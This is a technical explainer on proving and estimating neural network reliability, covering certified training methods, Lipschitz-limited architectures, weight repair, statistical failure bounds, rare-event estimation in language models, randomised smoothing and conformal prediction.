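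The tool's log often helps the user decide what to do next. If the gap between the highest output found so far and the highest bound among the open cases keeps shrinking, a longer run may succeed. If the number of open cases keeps growing while the highest bound hardly changes, a longer run will probably waste time.

Running a second tool is usually the easiest next step, because different tools fail on different tasks. On the set of classifiers trained for provability, α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties and Vibecheck proved 22, but Vibecheck took 4.2 seconds to find one counterexample that α,β-CROWN missed. Engineers should also repeat the attack with more starting points and smaller steps.

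When a network has few inputs, engineers can divide the input set themselves and verify each part separately. They then know what share of the domain is proved and which regions remain undecided. They can examine those regions in physical units, and may find that the aircraft or machine never operates there, or that the system can switch to a simpler function when it does.

It may help to divide a large network into parts, because verification algorithms need a great deal of memory. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong and colleagues present a method that makes an assumption about the values at an intermediate layer. It then proves that the first part of the network always satisfies the assumption, and that the second part satisfies the property whenever the assumption holds. If a proof fails, the method refines the assumption and tries again.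 On seven networks with 140 properties, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as existing tools. But the assumption has to be precise. In the two-neuron example, an assumption that gave only the ranges of z₁ and z₂ would lead back to the interval bound of 4.

If a tool has proved y ≤ 3 but cannot prove y ≤ 2.5 in time, the weaker property may be sufficient, provided the safety analysis tolerates an output of 3. Engineers have to take that limit from the analysis, not from what the tool can prove. If the analysis requires 2.5, they must record the property as open. Every open case counts as a failure in certified accuracy, so the network may be robust around a larger share of the test inputs than the certified accuracy.

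## Training a network so that its properties can be proved

Developers can reduce the number of unstable ReLUs during training, so that a verifier has fewer cases to split. Certified training does this by minimising a bound on the worst-case error, not just the error at the training examples. Image classifiers trained this way usually make more mistakes on unaltered images.

### Resisting attacks without yielding proofs

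Ordinary training reduces the error at the training examples but does not constrain how the network behaves near them. Many ReLUs may then switch within a small distance of a given input, which loosens the bounds.

Adversarial training can produce networks that withstand attacks but whose robustness is hard to prove. For each training image, the algorithm uses gradients to search for the change within ε that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered image correctly. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 2/255, the network classified 88.23% of the test images correctly, and 73.26% under a strong set of attacks. Yet a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 images.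 With ε = 8/255, the network classified 41.62% correctly under attack, and the verifier proved robustness for none of the 500.

Many of the unproved images may well be robust, but a failed attack does not prove it. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after an attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same ε that made the network classify it as a two.

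*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) estimated the share of unstable neurons by feeding 50 noisy copies of each image to networks that read handwritten digits. Adversarial training left far fewer unstable neurons than ordinary training, and training with interval bounds left about a third as many as an advanced adversarial method did. A drop from 60 unstable neurons to 20, for example, would reduce the maximum number of cases a verifier might have to check from about 10¹⁸ to about a million.

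### A loss made from interval bounds

Ideally, training would minimise the highest loss that any input x′ within ε of the training example x can cause:

max ℓ(f(x′), c) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here c is the correct class and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the softmax weight for class c. Finding this maximum exactly is as hard as verification. An attack gives a lower bound on it, because the attacked image is one of the permitted inputs. Interval bounds give an upper bound.

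To calculate the upper bound, Gowal and colleagues replace the correct class's score by its lowest possible value and every other score by its highest. The cross-entropy loss increases when the correct score falls or another score rises, so no permitted input can cause a higher loss than these worst-case scores. Suppose the intervals for three classes are:

- correct class: 2 to 4
- second class: 0 to 1
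- third class: −1 to 2.5

If the scores for the unaltered image are 3, 0.5 and 0.75, the ordinary loss is 0.17. The worst-case scores are 2, 1 and 2.5, which give a loss of 1.10. The proof fails because 2.5 is greater than 2. Training reduces the loss by changing the weights so that the 2 rises or the 2.5 falls.

The bound is tighter if the algorithm bounds the differences between scores directly, instead of first bounding each score in the last layer separately. For example, let the correct score be 3h + 1 and another score 3h, with h between 0 and 1. The separate intervals are [1, 4] and [0, 3], which would allow the wrong score to be higher by up to 3 − 1 = 2, although it is always 1 lower.

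With f̂ for the worst-case scores, the complete loss is

L = κ ℓ(f(x), c) + (1 − κ) ℓ(f̂, c).

Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lower κ to 0.5 and raise ε to its final value. When ε is zero, the two terms are equal and training is ordinary. If training started with the full ε, the intervals would be very wide in every layer, and the easiest way to narrow them would be to shrink the weights until the output hardly depended on the input. The gradual increase lets the network learn to classify first. Gowal and colleagues also found that making the final ε larger than the one to be proved improved results on new images.

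A variation of the earlier two-neuron example illustrates how this loss changes a network. Let x₂ have a weight w between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) + ReLU(x₁ − wx₂).

With both inputs in [−1, 1], the true maximum is 2 whatever the value of w, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2(1 + w). Minimising this bound therefore pushes w towards 0, where the bound is exact. At w = 0 the network ignores x₂, even if x₂ contains useful information. Training a network to minimise such bounds makes it easier to verify but less accurate.

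### Mixing the attack loss with the bound loss

The attack loss is usually too low and the interval loss too high, so newer methods combine them. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average:

L = α L_bound + (1 − α) L_attack, with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose an attack on the three-class example finds an image with scores 2.6, 0.7 and 1.4, which give a loss of 0.37. With α = 0.2, the mixed loss is 0.2 × 1.10 + 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.52. A related method, CC-IBP, averages the score differences instead of the losses.

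SABR first runs an attack, then calculates interval bounds over a box around the attacked image. The box extends only τε in each direction, with τ between 0 and 1. As τ approaches 0, SABR becomes adversarial training, and at τ = 1 the box covers the whole permitted set.

Neither MTL-IBP's nor SABR's loss is a guaranteed upper bound, so a low training loss doesn't prove that a network is robust. Developers rely on a complete verifier to split the remaining cases after training. Measurements by Mao and colleagues help explain why this works better than pure interval training. They compared the width of the interval bounds with that of the best possible bounds on a linear approximation of each network. When ε was small, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. A good verifier doesn't need tight intervals, and enforcing them reduces accuracy. When ε was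 large, the researchers found no such clear relationship.

De Palma improved the mixed methods further by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. An extra term in the loss keeps the last hidden layer of the new network close to the teacher's. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, this raised the standard accuracy of CC-IBP from 79.83% to 81.59% and its certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. With ε = 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point, while certified accuracy stayed about the same.

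### Why looser bounds often train better

One would expect tighter bounds to train better networks, but the opposite often happens. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same digit classifier with different bounds and ε = 0.3. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, where a higher number means that the method proves more:

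| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals for unstable neurons, exact formulas for the rest | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

In theory this should not happen, because a method that is always at least as tight as another can prove every property that the looser one can, on any network. With the best weights for each method, the tighter one must therefore give at least as high a certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that training fails to find the best weights for the tighter method, and offer two reasons.

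One reason is that the loss may jump. For an unstable ReLU, CROWN chooses 0 as the lower line if −l ≥ u, and z otherwise. If a neuron's input ranges from −1 to u, its lower line is 0 at u = 1 but z at u = 1.001, so the line's lowest value drops from 0 to −1. Training follows the slope of the loss, which gives no information about the other side of a jump. Interval bounds have no such jumps.

Zonotopes don't have them either, but their loss is sensitive, meaning that it curves strongly as the weights change. The slope u/(u − l) of each bounding line depends on the weights of the earlier layers, and the calculation multiplies these slopes from layer to layer. A training step that follows the current gradient of the loss may therefore make the bound worse.

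An explanation based on continuity and sensitivity fits the results in the table, but attempts to improve one of these properties often worsened the other or loosened the bounds. The explanation has therefore not yet led to a clearly better replacement for intervals, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes as central to all recent leading methods.

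Set-based training sends a zonotope through the network at every training step and penalises both the size of the output set and the error at its centre. Ladner and colleagues describe how CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, does this for many examples at once on a graphics processor.

### What interval bounds can and cannot certify

Interval bounds are less limited in principle than the examples suggest. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Baader and colleagues showing that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small or that training will find it.

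The network's form does, however, limit how narrow the output's interval can be. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each hidden neuron's contribution to the output either never falls or never rises as the input increases, so the width of its interval equals the total distance it moves. These widths add up to the width of the output's interval, and the output's total movement, up and down combined, cannot exceed the sum of these distances. The output's interval is therefore at least as wide as the output's total movement.

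Suppose a network with a single hidden layer must produce an output that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, a total change of 2. Interval bounds over the whole input range will then be at least 2 wide, whatever the weights or number of neurons, although the true output range is 1 wide. To tighten the bounds, engineers can use more layers, or split the input range at the peak and bound each part separately.

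### The price in accuracy

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark from the 2026 verification competition contains six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. CNN-7 is a common network design with seven layers, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The benchmark's creator ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
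|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

For comparison, Mao and colleagues' CNN-7 reached a standard accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. De Palma's adversarially trained network reached 78.16% at ε = 8/255. Training for resistance to attacks therefore lowers standard accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and training for provability lowers it by about another 21.

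In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, and these timeouts affect some comparisons more than others. At ε = 2/255, they could reverse the order of the wide and standard networks. The wide network appears about six points less robust, but if every timeout turned out to be provable, it would reach 74.61% and the standard network 72.62%. At ε = 8/255, a perfect verifier could raise the standard network's certified accuracy by at most 1.34 points. Better verification would not help with the roughly 20% of images that this network classifies correctly but that a small change can make it misclassify.

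Certified training reduces standard accuracy much less on easier tasks. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues used MTL-IBP to reach a standard accuracy of 99.18%, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training, and a certified accuracy of 98.37%. A network with a few physical inputs may also lose little accuracy, but developers have to measure this for their own task.

Certified networks also tend to fail on the same inputs. Mao and colleagues compared digit classifiers trained by six methods at ε = 0.3. For 452 of the 10,000 test images, the verifier could not certify any of the six networks. If the failures were independent, there would be almost no such images. Engineers who install two certified networks as backups for each other therefore can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

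A proof for small pixel changes also does not guarantee good performance under other disturbances. In tests with 15 kinds of image corruption, certified training greatly improved the results for some kinds and made them much worse for others, including changes in brightness.

### How researchers compare the methods

Every method has settings, such as κ, α or τ, that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Most publications report results for only one choice of settings per method, so which method appears best may depend on which accuracy its developers prioritized.

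In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) instead compare the Pareto fronts of methods. A combination of settings is on a method's Pareto front if no other combination is better on one figure without being worse on the other. For each method and benchmark, they ran three automatic searches of 100 training runs each.

Older methods improved considerably with better tuning. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, plain interval training reached a standard accuracy of 52.59% and a certified accuracy of 35.09%, while a comparable MTL-IBP network reached 55.29% and 34.49%. The newer methods had a clearer advantage at small ε, where SABR was generally better for standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. Some newer methods had also been poorly tuned. On TinyImageNet, SABR's standard accuracy rose from 28.85% in its original publication to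 40.61%, and its certified accuracy rose from 20.46% to 28.86%. Much of the apparent progress between methods was therefore due to differences in tuning.

Researchers commonly choose the settings by their results on the test images, which is a more serious problem for safety evidence. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments to make their figures comparable with earlier ones. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, choosing the settings on a held-out fifth of the training data instead, and every method had a worse front at ε = 2/255. Certified accuracies are therefore too optimistic when the settings are chosen on the test set, although each individual proof remains valid.

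### Architectures with a built-in Lipschitz limit

Developers can also design the network to limit how fast its scores change. If changing each input by at most ε changes each score by at most Lε, the difference between two scores changes by at most 2Lε. The decision is therefore robust whenever the winning score leads by more than 2Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 8/255, a lead of more than 0.063 is enough. A single run of the network gives the lead, which completes the proof.

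One design replaces the weighted sum in each neuron by a distance:

h = max |xⱼ − wⱼ| + b, taken over all inputs j.

If no input changes by more than ε, h cannot change by more than ε either. The same is true of any number of such layers in sequence, so this bound, unlike a product of matrix norms, does not loosen with depth.

De Palma names SortNet as the best-performing architecture of this type. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Lipschitz-limited networks outperform ReLU networks, whose certified accuracy remains around 35%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this ε. Similar architectures also work very well when ε limits the straight-line distance between images.

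The drawback is that the limit applies everywhere, including where the correct output should change quickly. If an estimate has to rise by 3 when an input rises by 1, a network with L = 1 cannot produce that rise. Multiplying the output by 3 solves this but also triples L. Distance-based networks are also difficult to train, as Jovanović and colleagues note.

### Losses from logical properties

Developers can turn other properties into a loss by measuring how far the network is from satisfying them. The inequality a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes the smaller of two values. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks, which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, becomes

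max(0, min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right) − y_clear).

If the algorithm calculates this loss only at inputs that were sampled or found by an attack, a loss of zero does not prove the property. To prove it, the algorithm can use the upper bounds of the four turn scores and the lower bound of y_clear over the whole input set. If the smallest upper bound is below that lower bound, the property holds for every input in the set.

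The input set need not be a cube of width 2ε. According to Ladner and colleagues, the safeNLP chatbot classifiers were trained with attacks run inside the same kind of paraphrase boxes that the verifier later checks.

Such a loss becomes zero as soon as the property holds, which leaves no margin for loose bounds, so developers often need to train for a stricter limit than the requirement. Adding the losses for several properties may also give too much weight to a property measured in feet compared with one measured in radians. A network can satisfy a rule such as "if the network recommends a turn, the turn must be to the left" by never recommending a turn. Developers should therefore keep the ordinary error in the loss and check how often each rule's condition occurs.

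### Retraining on counterexamples and repairing weights

When a verifier finds a counterexample, developers can add it to the training data with the correct output, retrain and run the verifier again. They can instead repair the network by finding the smallest change to a few weights that corrects the output. This is easy in the last layer, because the output depends linearly on that layer's weights.

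Suppose the two-neuron network has to satisfy y ≤ 1.8:

y = a₁ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + a₂ ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with a₁ = a₂ = 1.

- The verifier finds the counterexample (1, 1), where y = 2. Only the first neuron is active, so the repair lowers a₁ to 0.9.
- The output at (1, 1) is now 1.8, but (1, −1) still gives 2 because only the second neuron is active there.
- A second repair lowers a₂ to 0.9. The property now holds for the whole box.
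- At (0.5, 0), where the output was 1, it is now 0.9.

The last change is an error if 1 was correct. The effects of repairs in earlier layers can be harder to predict, because later layers combine the changed values.

Retraining can cause similar damage over a wider area, since it may change every weight. It is also not guaranteed to end, because each counterexample is a single point and the next one may lie just beside it. Training on the bounds of a small box around each counterexample covers more inputs per round. After each round, developers should repeat every earlier proof and compare the new outputs with the old ones over the whole operational design domain, since a new local fault may barely change average accuracy.

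### Certified training in practice

Developers should log the following figures on a fixed set of validation examples during training:

- the ordinary loss, the attack loss and the interval loss
- the share of unstable neurons and the share that are never active
- the width of the output intervals
- the share of examples that inexpensive bounds can prove

The true worst-case loss lies between the attack loss and the interval loss. If both are high, the network is not robust and a better verifier will not help. If the attack loss is low and the interval loss is high, the network may be robust but hard to verify, so a complete verifier or a larger α is worth trying.

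Complete verification takes too long to run on every version of the network. In their searches, Kaulen and colleagues tried interval bounds first and used tighter, slower bounds only for the images still unproved. They then ran α,β-CROWN only on selected networks from each front. Reducing its time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change the CIFAR-10 fronts, but it cut the total verification time for MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. A short limit is therefore enough for choosing between networks, but the final evidence may justify a longer one.

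To keep the test data independent, developers should use the validation set to choose all settings, including when to stop training. They should then evaluate the frozen network on the test set once. If they change the network because of the result, they need new test data before they can report a certified accuracy. Counterexamples from the test set become training data once developers retrain on them.

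Collapse to a constant output is the most obvious failure. In a task with ten equally frequent classes, standard and certified accuracy both settle at 10%, and the cross-entropy loss stays near ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The output intervals become very narrow, so developers who log only the bounds could mistake the collapse for success. A regression network's predictions cluster near the average of the training data. Raising ε more slowly, or keeping κ high for longer, often helps. Developers should restart from an earlier checkpoint, because neurons that have stopped responding are hard to reactivate.

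If certified accuracy is much higher on the training examples than on the validation examples, the network is overfitting. Mao and colleagues often found such overfitting with published settings and increased a penalty on the size of the weights until the two accuracies roughly matched.

They also found errors in how several programs handled batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread over a group of training examples. Some programs changed these statistics between the attack and the calculation of the loss, so the two steps used slightly different networks. The corrected version sets the statistics once per group and uses them for every part of the loss.

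## Estimating the probability of failure

When a network is too large to verify, or nobody can write a formula for the correct output, engineers can still measure how often it fails. They run it on many inputs, count the failures and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability at a stated confidence level.

### Counting failures in independent trials

Suppose the network fails on a random input with an unknown probability p. The chance that n independent trials produce no failure is

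(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If p were greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this chance would be less than δ. Engineers who have seen no failure can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

At 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.605. Showing that p is at most 0.00001 then takes about 460,000 trials, and showing that it is at most 10⁻⁹ takes about 4.6 billion. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only 1.5 times as many trials, while lowering the limit on p by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

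The 99% confidence level describes the test procedure, which passes a network whose failure probability exceeds the limit less than 1% of the time. The probability that a network which passed meets the limit may not be 99%, because it also depends on how good such networks usually are.

If the trials do produce failures, engineers can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k failures, it is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

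Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. When n is large and p small, the bound is close to a constant divided by n:

| Failures observed | Bound at 99% confidence | Trials needed to show p ≤ 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.61/n | 460,000 |
| 1 | 6.64/n | 664,000 |
| 2 | 8.41/n | 841,000 |
| 5 | 13.11/n | 1.31 million |
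| 10 | 20.14/n | 2.01 million |

Engineers have to fix the number of trials, n, in advance. Suppose they plan 460,000 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 664,000. A network with p = 0.00001 has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing rises from 1% to 1.6%. If they retrain the network because of the failure, they must start counting trials again from zero.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

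Aviation requirements limit failures per hour, whereas a test counts failures per input. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, connect the two. A program that processes K inputs per hour fails at least once in t hours with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

Their example allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs per second. The program may fail on at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. At that rate, engineers testing in real time would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. To show with 99% confidence that the program meets the limit, they would need to test for 4.6 times as long without a failure.

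A small network can run much faster than real time. At a million inputs per second, 4.6 billion trials take 77 minutes, but the 1.7 × 10¹⁵ trials for Butler and Finelli's example take about 53 years. Butler and Finelli also point out that checking each answer often takes longer than running the program. Fast testing therefore works only if a formula or a trusted table supplies the right answers and a simulator supplies the inputs.

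Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by a different route. They start from an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate and then sees the system work for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it works for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run without failure therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of lasting another million hours is only about 0.1%. An observer with strong prior grounds for confidence could claim more, but little of that confidence would come from the test.

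Littlewood and Strigini examined what evidence could justify confidence that a system will rarely fail. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, the expected chance of success in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten projects. A record of finding and fixing faults is also insufficient, because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. In one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate. Such a record is even weaker evidence for a neural network, since retraining may change every weight.

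Failure probabilities are still useful despite these arguments. Testing can establish a limit of one failure in 100,000 encounters, and engineers can combine a limit of that size with a monitor or a proof. Tests alone cannot establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour for a camera-based network.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by drawing inputs from a distribution q in which failures are common. Each failure then counts with a weight that corrects for this. If p(x) is the probability of input x in operation, the estimate is the average of

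p(x)/q(x) if the network fails on x, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network's only input is a disturbance x that follows the standard normal distribution, and the network fails when x is greater than 5. The failure probability is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million. If engineers centre the samples on 5 instead of 0, about half of them cause a failure. With 10,000 samples, the standard error of the estimated probability is 2.4% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 6 billion samples for the same precision.

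If the network also fails when x is below −4.5, the true failure probability is about 13 times higher. Samples centred on 5 practically never reach −4.5, so the engineers would get the same estimate as before, with the same small standard error. The method is still unbiased in theory, because the rare sample that did reach the missed region would have an enormous weight. Drawing a tenth of the samples from the original distribution limits the weights to ten, but finding the second region would still take millions of samples.

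In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on small transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would get the highest score when the input was a random string, such as a sequence of Python code fragments. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

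One method uses gradients to find input tokens that raise the target's score, then samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second did better on the larger ones. Both clearly beat ordinary sampling, but for the rarest targets they often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, which an assessor who saw nothing else might mistake for excellent reliability.

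Wu and Hilton also describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. No search can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. Engineers define a score s(x) that rises as the input gets closer to a failure, such as the best wrong class's score minus the correct one's. For rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where L_K marks a failure,

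P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_K₋₁).

The algorithm might start with 1,000 random inputs and set the first level so that 100 of them reach it. It discards the rest, copies the 100 until there are 1,000 again, and moves each copy by small random steps. The steps follow the input distribution, and the algorithm rejects any that would take a copy below the level. It then sets the next level in the same way. After nine levels, each reached by a tenth of the inputs, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. If the steps made the copies fully independent, the standard error would be about 28% of the estimate.

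The method can miss a failure if the score does not worsen as inputs approach it. For example, a classifier may gradually become less certain as an image gets darker, but also fail abruptly on one unusual pattern of reflections. After a few levels, all the surviving images are dark. The final estimate then includes only failures caused by darkness, and repeated runs agree because they all follow the same decline in certainty. Engineers can repeat the calculation with a different score and test known difficult conditions separately, but neither step proves that they have found every failure region.

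### Estimates from a model's internals

A method that needs to find a failing input is limited by how well it searches, so Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability from the values inside the network. Their quadratic logit decomposition records these values just before the output layer for a set of inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 records, this gives 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the target output.

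The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. Suppose both parts are zero except on one input in 1,000, where each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The parts are then uncorrelated, but they are always nonzero together. If the network fails when both are +1, its failure probability is 0.001 × 1/4 = 0.00025. Treating the parts as independent gives 0.0005 × 0.0005 = 0.00000025, which is 1,000 times too low.

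In the language model tests, the method mostly overestimated the probability. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this bias was systematic and especially strong for the rarest outputs. They replaced the recombination with multilevel splitting on the model's internal values. Their version fits a probability distribution to recorded values, then moves samples through that distribution towards the target output. It needs no search through text. Its estimates were closer to the true probabilities on average, although the errors varied more from token to token.

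The method's main weakness is its fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to extreme values that were more common in the real network than in the fitted distribution. The sampler can also generate internal values that no actual text produces. Any such method can miss a mechanism that none of the recorded inputs activated. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their method as "not a formal safety-certification method".

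They also found that the ranking of the methods depends on how underestimates and overestimates are weighted. When the two counted about equally, their method was better on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did better because it overestimates. An assessor would usually prefer an overestimate too, but neither method guarantees one. The reference values are also uncertain for probabilities this small, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of 48%.

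*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that calculates the mean, variance and skewness of each layer's values directly from the weights, without sampling. For probabilities too small for the available number of samples, this was more accurate than any sampling method tested. Always estimating zero also beat ordinary sampling, because a single occurrence of the event among few samples produces a large overestimate. Parulekar and Liu note that these results are for networks with random weights and inputs from a simple known distribution. Training gives the weights a structure that such a calculation may not capture.

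Some newer work deals with language models that choose their answers partly at random. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal values to make harmful answers common, then reweight the answers as in importance sampling. This method would still miss harmful answers that the altered model rarely gives. Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small evaluation to the number of queries expected in service, which works only if the rarest cases follow the same statistical pattern as the measured ones.

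### Counting the violating share of an input set

Engineers can also calculate what share of an input set violates a property, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call quantitative verification. The method splits the set into parts, as in branch and bound, and classifies each part as proved safe, proved violating or undecided. The share of the set in the proved violating parts is a lower bound on the violating share, and adding the share in the undecided parts gives an upper bound.

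The earlier network y = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|), with both inputs between −1 and 1, shows how the two limits approach each other. Let the property be y ≤ 1.5, and assume the tool can compute exact bounds on each part:

- x₁ from −1 to 0.5: y is at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so this 75% of the square is safe.
- x₁ from 0.75 to 1: y is at least 2x₁, so this 12.5% is violating, apart from points exactly on the limit.
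- x₁ from 0.5 to 0.75: undecided, so the violating share lies between 12.5% and 25%.
- Within that strip, x₂ from −0.75 to 0.75: y is at most 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so this part is safe as well.

The violating share now lies between 12.5% and 15.6%. The exact value is 9/64, or 14.1%. Unlike sampling, this calculation cannot silently miss a failure region, because every part without a proof counts towards the upper limit.

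The result is a share of the input volume. To get a failure probability, engineers have to weight each part by how often its inputs occur in operation. They can also start from the forbidden outputs and work backwards to the inputs that cause them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe several of these preimage methods.

The number of boxes limits what counting can achieve. Undecided boxes collect along the boundary between safe and violating inputs. With five inputs, that boundary usually has four dimensions, so narrowing the gap between the upper and lower limits by a factor of ten takes roughly 10,000 times as many boxes. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that an exact counting algorithm took hours on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and ran out of time after 24 hours on slightly larger ones.

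### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify local robustness for networks of any size. Engineers make many copies of the input x, add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each input value, run the network f on each noisy copy and take the most frequent answer. This answer estimates g(x), the output of the smoothed classifier, which is the class that f would return most often over infinitely many copies.

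Suppose f returns class c for at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. If someone moves the input by a straight-line distance r, the noise distribution moves too. In the worst case, the share of class c falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Class c keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, so g cannot change its answer within a radius of

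R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Engineers cannot observe p directly, so they use a lower bound. If the network classifies all of 100,000 noisy copies correctly, then p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the radius is about 3.8σ. Classifying a million copies correctly would increase the radius only to about 4.3σ. If the network misclassified 1% of the 100,000 copies, the radius would drop to about 2.3σ.

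If σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 3.8σ is 0.95. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, this radius covers a change of up to 4.4 brightness steps, each 1/255 of the scale, in every value at once. For an image with 150,528 values, it covers only 0.6 steps, because many small changes add up to a large straight-line distance. More noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

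The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f, which may misclassify even the image at the centre of the certified region. The calculation therefore gives no guarantee for an aircraft that carries only f. An aircraft that carries the smoothed classifier has to run f on many noisy copies of each image, and because the number of copies is finite, the resulting vote may occasionally differ from g's output.

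The error rate also applies to each certificate separately, so among 10,000 certified images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average. To be 99.9% confident in all 10,000 together, engineers can use an error rate of 10⁻⁷ for each, which reduces the radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The confidence statement is unusually reliable here because a random number generator produces the noise and the trials are independent.

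### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to each output. Engineers set aside n examples that played no part in training and measure the network's error on each. To cover a share 1 − α of new cases, they sort the errors and take the one at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose engineers know the true remaining life of 999 bearings and choose α = 0.01. Then k is 990. If the 990th smallest error in the network's estimates is 12 hours, they report each new estimate with a margin of ±12 hours. Whatever the network's structure, if the new bearing comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 990 is 99%.

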